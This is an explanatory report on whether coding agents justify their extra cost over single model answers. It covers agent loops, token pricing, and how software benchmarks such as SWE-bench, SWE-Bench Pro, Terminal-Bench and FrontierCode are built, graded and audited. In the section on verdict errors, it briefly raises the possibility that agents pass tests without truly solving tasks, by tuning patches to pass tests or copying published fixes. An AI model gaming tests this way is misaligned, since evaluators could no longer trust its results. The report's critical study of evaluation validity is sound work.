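# Evaluating Coding Agents: Does the Extra Cost Buy Capability?

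## What a coding agent adds to a language model

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It can search a code repository, edit files, run commands and revise its work when something fails. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenHands. An agent usually costs more per task than asking the same model once, often at least ten times as much. Buyers and evaluators therefore have to ask whether the extra money yields working code that the model would not have produced without the loop.

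A language model takes in text as tokens, which are numbered fragments of words or code, and generates a reply one token at a time. In a plain chat, it only replies to the user and doesn't change files on anyone's computer.

Tool calls get around this limit. A developer sends the model a question and a list of operations it may request, such as running a shell command. The model can reply with a structured request for one of them. The model "never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text.

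That software is called the scaffold, or harness. It gives the model its tools, manages the text the model receives at each step (the context), and determines when to stop. Designs vary widely. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that they had between zero and 37 tools. But every agent that let the model act by itself gave it ways to read, search, edit and execute code.

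### One bug, followed through the loop

In an invented example, a small program writes monthly sales reports, and a user files an issue saying that the report crashes if a shop sold nothing that month. The scaffold sends the model the issue, some standing instructions and the list of tools. The model outputs a request to search the repository for "average", and the scaffold runs the search and appends the matches to the model's input. One match is a function that divides total sales by the number of sales, so it divides by zero when a month has no sales. The model outputs a request to edit the function so that it returns 0 for such a month, then a request to run the project's tests.

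One test fails. Its error message shows that the yearly report needs the value `None` for a month without data, because a zero would lower the yearly average. The model changes 0 to `None` and the tests pass. It then writes a message that contains no tool call, and the loop ends.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's product, in which the agent queries the model, executes the tool call, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. An attempt is one complete run of the agent on one task. Real attempts tend to be longer than the invented one. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces a 31-round fix to the astronomy library Astropy, in which the model planned in round 1, wrote a script to reproduce the bug in round 10, and was still running tests in round 28. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues,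 2024) reports a similar pattern in an early agent, which began by reproducing the bug or searching for its location, and from the fifth step on mostly alternated between editing code and running it.

If the user instead pastes the issue into a chat window, the model has no access to the code, so it can guess or ask. The user then does the scaffold's work by hand, finding the right file and pasting it in, copying the suggested fix back, running the tests, and pasting in the error message. After a few exchanges, the patch may well be identical to the agent's.

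### Why a loop costs more than an answer

Providers charge by the token, and more for output than for input. A scaffold such as Codex resends the whole conversation at every step, including each file and test log. The total input therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, as Bolin acknowledges. Caching reduces the cost. If a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its earlier computation and charge much less for that part.

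Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists four prices per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable generally available model: $8 for input, $40 for output, $10 for writing new text to the cache and $0.20 for rereading it. A single answer with 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs 8 cents. An agent might instead start from a 10,000-token prompt and run for 30 rounds. If the model writes 300 tokens and a tool returns 1,700 in each round, the context grows by 2,000 tokens per round. In total, the scaffold sends 1.17 million input tokens, although only 68,000 of them are new. The table shows what that run would cost with Fable 5.2 and with GPT-6 Astra, using the rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models* for Astra.

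| | Tokens | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, written to the cache | 68,000 | $0.68 | $0.85 |
| Earlier context, reread from the cache | 1,102,000 | $0.22 | $1.10 |
| Output | 9,000 | $0.36 | $0.45 |
| Total | | $1.26 | $2.40 |

At Fable's prices the agent costs about 16 times as much as the single answer. Without caching it would cost $9.72, or about 120 times as much. Doubling the run to 60 rounds would raise the input to 4.14 million tokens, three and a half times as many. (The two price columns are only a rough comparison between models, because different models cut the same text into different numbers of tokens.)

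Rereading is the cost most exposed to price changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had cut this charge by 75%. At the company's usual rate, a tenth of the input price, rereading in the Fable example would cost 88 cents instead of 22. Cost figures for agents therefore go out of date quickly, even when the agent hasn't changed.

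Caching can also fail. By default, Anthropic keeps cached text for only five minutes after its last use, so the cache can expire while a slow test suite runs. If it expired just before the final round of the example, the run would cost about 65 cents more, an increase of half. Changing the list of tools partway through has a similar effect. Some charges are not for the model's tokens. OpenAI bills $10 per thousand web searches and at least 3 cents for a 20-minute session in a hosted container, the isolated environment where commands run.

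Measurements of where the tokens go match the arithmetic. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of bugs that need edits in several places, cache reads made up 96% of Claude Code's input. Bai and colleagues ran eight models in OpenHands on 500 real software issues and found that the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. That multiple overstates how many tokens the loop itself adds, since the chats concerned different and presumably easier problems. *CangjieBench* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because the tasks stay the same, all in a little-used programming language called Cangjie. A direct answer took about 1,000 tokens, while one command-line agent took 34,000 to 36,000 and another took 221,000 to 248,000. The model's own output made up about half the tokens in a direct answer but under 3% in the agent runs, where nearly all the tokens were documentation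 and earlier turns.

A scaffold that trims what it resends can end up costing more. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed 38.4% of the tokens that tools had returned, and the bill rose by 6.8% because the agent used extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

### Three meanings of "buys capability"

When a vendor or researcher reports that an agent solves more tasks than a model, the result can have three explanations. The agent may solve tasks that the model would not solve in any reasonable number of tries. It may solve tasks that the model would also have solved with more tries or better context. Or it may solve the same tasks with less effort from a person. Only the first is new capability in the strict sense, though a buyer may have good reason to pay for the other two.

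*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the strict sense. A system's capability boundary is the set of problems it solves at least once given unlimited attempts, each with a fixed number of interaction rounds, T. One system expands capability over another if its set contains a problem that the other's lacks. If both can solve a problem but one does so more reliably, the more reliable system improves efficiency. The definitions come from a study of how training changes a small model with a search tool, but they also apply when comparing an agent with a single answer.

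Their example of a task that needs interaction is a question about the nationality of a certain film's director. The second search depends on the name that the first one returns, so a system limited to one search cannot answer the question, no matter how many times it restarts. A similar task in software would be fixing a bug when the fix requires a long identifier that a running service returns and that appears nowhere in the repository. An agent can query the service, while a model without tools would have to guess the identifier character by character.

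A language model without tools could guess a correct patch, because models choose their tokens partly at random and almost any patch has some minute chance of appearing. With unlimited tries, it could solve nearly every problem, so an evaluator has to set a reasonable limit on the number of tries. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) shows mathematically that the chance of reproducing unpredictable information falls exponentially with the amount of it, while a tool can deliver it in one call. Under any fixed token budget, tools therefore enlarge the set of problems a model can solve in principle.

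The sales-report bug is very different. The code could plausibly return perhaps two or three values for an empty month, and a model that saw the right file and answered ten times would probably write `None` at least once. The failing test provided a useful way to tell the right answer from the wrong ones, but it didn't give the model a solution it couldn't have produced otherwise.

Published comparisons often don't separate gains in capability from the effect of spending more. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark that grades patches for real GitHub issues with tests the system does not see. With files chosen by a keyword search and one chance to write a patch, the model resolved 2.67% of the tasks. It resolved 11% when working in a loop with only a command line, and 18% in the SWE-agent scaffold. The average costs for resolved tasks were $0.13, $1.46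 and $1.67, respectively. Some of the improvement may be a gain in capability, but the baseline got only one answer per task, and the money for one SWE-agent run would have bought about a dozen.

It might also have done better with better files. In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) put the code itself into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts very long inputs, and gave it no tools. The model resolved 38% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset, against 32% for carefully tuned scaffolds. For that model at least, much of a scaffold's benefit seems to have come from supplying the right context. How far the result generalises is unclear. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) concluded that SWE-bench works well for testing agents but less well for testing patches written from one long prompt. All these experiments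 used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so they illustrate the distinction but are weaker evidence of where today's agents fall.

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) gives a similar warning from outside coding. It compared agents that answer questions about images with versions that had no tools. Tool access did not consistently let the agents solve problems that the tool-free versions could not, and many calls merely confirmed an answer the model could reach without them. Image questions rarely depend on running anything, so the result may not transfer to software. But it does show that a large number of tool calls is poor evidence that the tools were necessary.

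Benchmark scores don't measure saved effort, so it is the easiest of the three benefits to undervalue. In the Fable example, the agent costs $1.18 more than a single answer, which equals the cost of 71 seconds of an engineer's time at $60 an hour. Finding a file, pasting it into a chat, running the tests and pasting back the failure will usually take longer than that, so the agent can pay for itself even if it solves no additional tasks. The engineer has to review the patch either way.

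### Why "general model" is a blurred term

The comparison so far has been between a bare model and an agent, but few products are now bare models. Chat services can search the web and run code. Anthropic runs some of these tools on its own servers, where a developer who sends one request may unknowingly pay for a short agent loop, with several searches or code executions before it returns a reply.

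Training further blurs the line between model and scaffold by moving some of what the scaffold used to contribute into the model's weights. Anthropic describes its standard formats for shell commands and file editing as "trained-in" because it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs that used those exact formats, and Claude calls them more reliably than a custom equivalent. On its page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic presents a general-purpose model for finance, science and programming. It advertises that the model tests its own work and coordinates subagents, which are further copies of a model that each take on part of a job.

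The question "Is the agent better than the model?" is incomplete because every test measures a system made up of a model, its reasoning-effort setting (how much it works through a problem before it answers) and a scaffold. This is true even when the maintainers of SWE-bench want to compare models alone. Their Bash Only leaderboard runs every model in the same minimal loop, mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a command line. A fair claim about an agent should specify both the expensive system and the cheaper baseline.

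To find out which kind of benefit an agent offers, an evaluator first needs to understand how benchmarks grade patches and how often the grades are wrong. The evaluator then needs to choose a baseline and check how much of the difference comes from the scaffold when the model stays fixed. Before looking for tasks that only the agent solves, the evaluator needs to count all the costs and compare the systems at equal spending. Vendors' unpublished results can inform the decision to a limited extent, and a trial on the buyer's own code can test whether the benefit appears there.

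## How software benchmarks are built and graded

Most benchmarks for coding agents reuse work that programmers have already done. On GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, a user reports a bug or requests a feature by opening an issue. A programmer then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. A merged pull request that fixed an issue gives a benchmark builder a problem, a working solution and often a set of tests. The builder can restore the code to its state before the fix and give the issue to an AI system.

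Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned this idea into a procedure that later benchmarks have mostly copied or reacted against.

### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

The researchers started with the 100 most downloaded packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software, because popular projects tend to have clearer guidelines and better tests. They looked up the packages' repositories and licences, then chose 12 projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library Matplotlib. They collected 93,139 pull requests from these projects.

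A pull request became a candidate task if maintainers had merged it, its text linked it to an issue (with a phrase such as "fixes #24"), and it changed at least one test file. Only 11,407 pull requests met all three conditions.

A script then split each candidate into hidden tests (the changes to test files) and a reference patch (all other changes). The task description came from the text of the issue, excluding comments written after work on the fix began, since those might give away the answer.

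Old code runs only with the right versions of Python and of the packages it depends on. Jimenez and colleagues set up environments with these versions by hand, one for each release of each project. Building one for each task would have made installation more reliable, but it would have taken far too long.

Finally, they restored the old code, installed it, added the hidden tests and recorded which ones passed. Then they applied the reference patch and ran the same tests again. They discarded about half the candidates because a step failed, and others because no test changed from fail to pass. They also dropped tasks whose tests called a function introduced by the reference patch, because nobody could guess the function's name from the issue.

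| | Pull requests | Candidates | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 projects | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 |
| Django | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| Matplotlib | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 |
| Flask | 2,434 | 107 | 11 |

About 2.5% of the pull requests passed the filters, which favour projects whose programmers link their fixes to issues, write tests for those fixes and keep old versions easy to install. Django and Matplotlib started with almost the same number of pull requests, but Django supplied more than four times as many tasks.

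### When a task counts as resolved

The two test runs produce two lists of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the reference patch is applied, so they check whether a new patch fixes the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass in both runs, so they check whether the new patch breaks something that used to work. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

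To grade a system's patch, the evaluator restores the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The task is resolved if every test on both lists passes. A missing test counts as a failure, and so does a patch that still won't apply after a script has tried to repair its formatting. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old test scores the same as no patch.

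The evaluator runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break another part of the project and still count as a success. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) also point out this gap.

Because the grade depends only on the patch, researchers can use the same tasks to compare an agent with a model that answers once. The first published results came from single answers. Claude 2, the best model at the time, resolved 1.96% of the tasks when given files chosen by keyword search.

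One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation from Python code. Its Napoleon extension has a setting that changes how it formats a function's parameters. A user reported that with the setting on, Napoleon didn't format the "Other Parameters" section properly, and pointed to the code that seemed to be at fault. Jimenez and colleagues gave the issue to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained to write patches, along with the full text of the files that the reference patch edits. The input came to about 21,000 tokens.

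SWE-Llama edited the right function, but its version behaved as if the setting were always on. The reference patch checks the setting first. One of the hidden tests generates documentation with the setting off and compares it with the expected text. That test failed, so the verdict was "not resolved". The patch would probably have satisfied the user who filed the issue, but it would have changed the documentation of everyone who had left the setting off.

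### Verified: removing the unfair tasks

Hidden tests can also reject good solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user filed an issue asking whether a function was meant to accept an option called `copy` and then ignore it. In the pull request discussion, the maintainers decided to phase the option out, so the hidden test requires a deprecation warning with particular wording. A system that sees only the issue can't know that the maintainers wanted a warning or how to word it.

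To find such cases, OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers, who screened 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or more was enough to remove the task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Counting other faults, 68.3% of the tasks were removed. From the remaining 540 or so, OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could, then picked others at random to reach 500.

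A typical task that remains after filtering comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the hidden test checks that the function handles that input.

OpenAI acknowledges that the rule probably removed some good tasks too. The filtering raised GPT-4o's score in the best open-source scaffold from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if many of the discarded tasks were nearly impossible.

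Unfortunately, the screening also reduced the share of long tasks. The developers estimated that 22% of the original tasks, or roughly 380 of those screened, would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. Only 45 tasks of that length are in Verified. If OpenAI kept nearly all the tasks that passed, about one in eight long tasks passed, compared with more than one in three shorter ones. Longer tasks seem more likely to involve a vague request or several acceptable solutions, so screening for fairness also removes much of the harder work.

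### Pro: longer changes, with the requirements written out

SWE-Bench Pro is meant to keep the longer tasks and fix their descriptions. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) objected in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one or two lines. They excluded tasks that needed changes of ten lines or fewer. The average reference patch in Pro changes 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines in one or two files in the original SWE-bench.

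Each task begins with a problem statement rewritten in the style of a GitHub issue. Human writers add a list of requirements based on what the tests check. If the reference patch adds or changes public functions or classes, they also add an interface, which gives the names and file locations the tests expect.

Their example comes from Open Library, the Internet Archive's catalogue of books. The request is to look up a book's details in Google Books when Amazon has none. The requirements are that the new function must be called `stage_from_google_books`, and that if Google Books returns several matches for one book number, the code must log a warning and import nothing. The Internet Archive's programmers settled these details while writing the feature, whereas a system working on the Pro version is given them in the prompt.

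With these additions, GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks, but it resolved only 8.4% with the problem statement alone. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. That explanation fits function names, which have to match the ones the tests use. It doesn't fit the rule about several matches, because a maintainer would care if a system imported the wrong book. The experiment doesn't separate these two kinds of failure. Either way, a high score on Pro is much stronger evidence that a system can carry out a detailed specification than that it could have written one.

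Pro also guards against contamination, the exposure of a model to tasks or their solutions during training. Its 1,865 tasks fall into three sets:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories. Deng and colleagues keep it private so that they can later check whether developers have tuned their systems to the public set.
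- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 codebases that they obtained from startups. The code stays private, but they publish the scores.

All the open-source repositories have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. It is a much weaker safeguard than keeping code private, since anyone can still download the open-source repositories.

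Scores on the commercial set were far lower. GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones. But in a separate set of runs with a spending limit of $2 per task, its public score was 25.9%, so the gap means little unless both runs had the same limit. (Despite all the human checking, later audits found faulty tasks in both Verified and Pro, which the next section takes up.)

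### SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live: a supply of fresh tasks

A fixed set of public tasks becomes less reliable over time. SWE-bench has been online since 2023, so the training data of any model trained since then may include its issues and their fixes. One remedy is to keep collecting new issues, which is practical only if their environments can be built automatically.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev et al., 2025) automated the whole procedure. It started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 repositories written mostly in Python, and filters similar to SWE-bench's reduced these to 153,400. A language model then read each project's documentation and wrote installation instructions, which it revised when they failed. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. The usual check, running the tests before and after applying the reference patch, left 21,336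 tasks, over nine times as many as in SWE-bench.

Instead of having people screen the tasks, the team trained a model on the ratings that developers had given for Verified, but the model is a weak substitute. On 413 held-out examples, it judged correctly whether the tests were fair 67% of the time. It judged the clarity of the issue correctly 79% of the time, but 329 of the 413 examples had the same label, so giving every issue that label would have done just as well. The team publishes the model's ratings as a guide and warns that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone.

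Most of SWE-rebench's 21,336 tasks are meant for training. The benchmark started with 294 of them, from 169 repositories. The team runs every model five times in the same simple scaffold, and the leaderboard marks any result that includes issues older than the model. When the team compared open models on SWE-bench Verified and on tasks from March and April 2025, every model scored lower on the new tasks. One version of DeepSeek-V3 fell from 39.7% to 21.3%, and Qwen2.5-72B fell from 11.3% to 9.3%. Contamination may explain part of the drop. The lack of screening may also contribute, and Badertdinov and colleagues expect lower scores on their tasks than on a set curated by hand.

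SWE-bench-Live, another 2025 benchmark, also uses an automated pipeline to keep adding recent issues. The protection is temporary in both benchmarks. An issue from April 2025 was new to models released that spring, but models released in late 2026 could have trained on its solution.

### Terminal-Bench: grading the result of work at a command line

Terminal-Bench's contributors write its tasks themselves instead of drawing them from pull requests. The tasks range from compiling code and training models to system administration and security. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task consists of an instruction, an isolated container, a set of tests and a reference solution. The system works at a command line inside the container, and the tests then check whether it has carried out the instruction.

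Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reproduces the instruction for a task in version 4.0. The system must write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. Hidden tests first compare the replacement's answers with those of the original library on many kinds of network, including empty ones. They then time the replacement on pairs of random networks with 300 nodes, where it must be at least 5,000 times as fast as the original on average. The tests don't depend on how the code works inside, so they can accept solutions that the task's author didn't think of. But the prompt has to be very explicit, so it describes what the tests will check and lists the features that the system can leave out.

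Terminal-Bench changes often, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same version. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* counts 80 tasks at the benchmark's launch in May 2025, 89 in version 2.0 that November and 66 in version 4.0. Terminal-Bench (2026) announced repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, which improved the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 by 12.1%. Version 3.0 then brought in harder tasks, on which the best system, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, scored only 34.4%. Version 4.0 removed tasks that had become too easy and reset the limits on time, memory and processing power, so fewer attempts ran out of time.

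*TerminalWorld* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, argues that tasks in existing terminal benchmarks often differ from developers' real work, so a high score may not reflect competence at routine jobs. This seems a fair warning to buyers, since few developers ever have to make a library 5,000 times faster. The mismatch matters less to an evaluator testing whether an agent can solve hard, well-defined problems.

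### FrontierCode: would a maintainer merge it?

A maintainer might still reject a patch that passes every test, perhaps because it duplicates an existing function or rewrites files unrelated to the issue. FrontierCode tries to measure whether a maintainer would accept the patch. It comes from Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, Devin.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's first version, released in June. The current version uses largely the same method. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. The prompts are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. They include the project's general rules for testing and style, but the system has to work out much of what the maintainer wants.

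For each task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria and marks each one as blocking or non-blocking. Failing a blocking criterion would stop a merge, for example because the patch gives a wrong result or changes files outside the agreed set. Non-blocking criteria cover qualities like readability. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, so a patch that meets every blocking criterion but misses non-blocking ones worth a fifth of the total weight would score 80%.

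Ordinary hidden tests check many of FrontierCode's criteria, and commands check that the project still builds. Other checks are less common. The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code and requires them to fail, because a test that passes there can't have detected the bug. A language model judges the patch's quality. Another language model tool adjusts the hidden tests if a patch is sound but uses different function names. Pro handles the same problem by specifying which names to use. FrontierCode lets the agent choose, but some of its verdicts then depend on a language model's judgement.

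One published task comes from a C++ project called jsonschema. The system has to write a helper called `LOG_WARNING`, which prints warnings to the standard error stream, and use it for every warning in the code. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same either way, but if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new place. The maintainer had made using the helper for the whole warning a blocking criterion, so the patch scores zero. It would have passed a test of the program's output, and another maintainer might have merged it with a comment.

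To make the criteria harder to cheat, each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong solution. The author also checks whether a valid but unusual solution fails. A researcher at Cognition then reviews every task.

Version 2.0 appeared on 27 October 2026. It draws on 55% more repositories than version 1.1 and has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference patches change 89% more lines. Cognition also put more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in related code, the system should find and fix both. The table gives the scores Cognition published at launch, with each model at its best reasoning effort.

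| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

All eight models score within 11 points of each other on version 1.1, but their scores span 28 points on version 2.0. These scores differ from resolve rates because a passing patch can earn less than full marks. Opus 5.5 must therefore have cleared all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably in more.

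Lu and colleagues said at launch that they had no plans to publish the benchmark's tasks, to keep models from training on them. Secrecy protects the benchmark better than copyleft licences or recent dates do, but it means outsiders can check whether the blocking criteria are reasonable only in the few examples Cognition has chosen to show.

### What the tasks leave out

Verified still mostly tests small repairs. Brand and Denain report that 87% of its tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% reorganise existing code. All the tasks are in Python, and nearly half come from Django. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Pro adds JavaScript, TypeScript and Go, and many more feature requests, but has little or no Java, C++ or Rust.

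These benchmarks contain few unclear requests because a grader needs to know what counts as a correct answer. SWE-bench Verified removes them, SWE-Bench Pro clarifies them, and Terminal-Bench's tasks are written to avoid them. FrontierCode keeps some of the uncertainty, but Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that the agent works autonomously in a container. The agent therefore can't ask for clarification the way a programmer unsure about the `copy` option in scikit-learn would have.

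Benchmarks built from merged pull requests also leave out most design choices, because somebody has already decided that each change was worth making and roughly how large it should be. SWE-bench and its successors can't measure how well an agent advises against a feature, since an agent that submits no patch fails.

Most tasks are also short compared with a real project. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) is an attempt to fill that gap with 20 very long tasks. Agents used an average of 27 million tokens per attempt and solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. With so few tasks, solving one more raises a system's score by five percentage points.

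Maintainability is harder to measure because the tests run as soon as the patch is finished. FrontierCode's maintainers use criteria like the one for `LOG_WARNING` to try to predict whether the code will still be easy to change a year later, but none of these benchmarks includes a later check.

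## Checking that the benchmark's verdicts are right

A benchmark's tests can reject a patch that fixes the issue, usually because they check for something not mentioned in the issue. They can also accept a patch that doesn't fix it, because they never run the faulty part. If each error is as common for an agent as for a cheaper baseline, the measured difference between the two will be smaller than the real one.

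Suppose an agent correctly solves 60% of the tasks and the baseline 40%, while the tests reject one correct patch in ten and accept one wrong patch in five. The agent then scores 62% (54 points from correct patches and 8 from wrong ones) and the baseline scores 48%, so the measured gap is 14 points instead of 20. In general, if the tests accept a share *a* of correct patches and a share *b* of wrong ones, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by *a* − *b*. The cost of each extra solved task also looks 43% higher than it is, because the same extra spending appears to buy 14 more solutions per hundred tasks instead of 20.

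Unequal errors can widen the gap instead. If the tests accepted half of the agent's wrong patches but still only a fifth of the baseline's, the agent would score 74% and lead by 26 points. This could happen because an agent can revise its patch until the project's existing tests pass, so its mistakes may be harder to catch than those of a model that answers once. An agent may also copy the published fix. The patch is then correct, but passing the tests is weak evidence that the agent could have written it.

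### Tasks that reject correct patches

OpenAI had screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tasks in 2024, but many remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the problems they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks: 35.5% had tests that required implementation details the issue doesn't specify, 18.8% had tests that checked for features the issue doesn't mention, and 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

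One of the faulty tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted its diagram generator to read type hints, which give a variable's type. The programmer who added this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. A patch that draws the right diagrams but gives its helper a different name fails because the tests can't import `get_annotation`. In a SymPy task, the original pull request fixed three bugs in one function, but the description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

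The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which were ones a strong model had struggled with. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If no system could pass those fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so small differences near the top meant very little. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro.

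OpenAI retracted that advice in July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, AI agents with access to the code investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

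Most of the faults resembled those in Verified: tests that were too strict, prompts that left out requirements, and prompts that pointed to the wrong behaviour. But some tests were too lenient and let incomplete work pass. The engineers considered leniency the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review.

Meanwhile, the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the sound tasks could account for at most 70 of those points, so at least 10 came from broken tasks. Lenient tests explain some of the passes on broken tasks. A system might also guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code or already know the answer.

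### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

In October, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) released a repaired version of the public tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

Two AI audits checked the benchmark's tasks for faults. In the first, an agent compared each task's instructions with its hidden tests and reference patch. In the second, four strong systems attempted every task, and a language model judged whether the system or the task was at fault for each failure. The second audit flagged 39 tasks that the first had missed, because some faults become visible only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. Together, the audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags.

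One faulty task requires a scan of the applications installed on a Mac. Its instructions were to preserve each application's name exactly. When the scan can't read a name, agents that followed the instructions returned `Sample.app`, but the hidden test requires `Sample`. No system passed the original version. The engineers then added an instruction to drop the `.app` ending in this case, and all five systems that tried the new version solved it.

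The engineers always required the instructions to state every behaviour that a hidden test checks, without explaining how the reference patch implements it. They never loosened a test to match the instructions, since that would change what the task measures. If the tests were at fault, they usually discarded the task. In one such task, the tests covered only the error handling of a new cache, so a cache that never stored anything would pass.

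A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then checked each repair by writing a solution from the edited instructions alone. The repair went into the release only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A pass is good evidence that the instructions now contain enough information, though it can't guarantee that the tests accept every valid solution.

The table counts each task once, under its main fault.

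| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The instructions give away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 |
| The tests check too little, or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The grading software or container is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Just over half of the 480 tasks are in the table because of problems with the grading software or container, and many of those repairs only narrowed the set of tests that ran, to prevent crashes and timeouts. The total therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of Pro's verdicts were unreliable. The first four rows cover 212 tasks, or 29% of the original set, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

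Dan and colleagues then tested 11 systems on the repaired tasks, giving each attempt 50 minutes.

| Model | Scaffold | All 642 tasks | 51 Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | mini-SWE-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | mini-SWE-agent | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 95.5% | 82.4% |
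| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| Inkling | mini-SWE-agent | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

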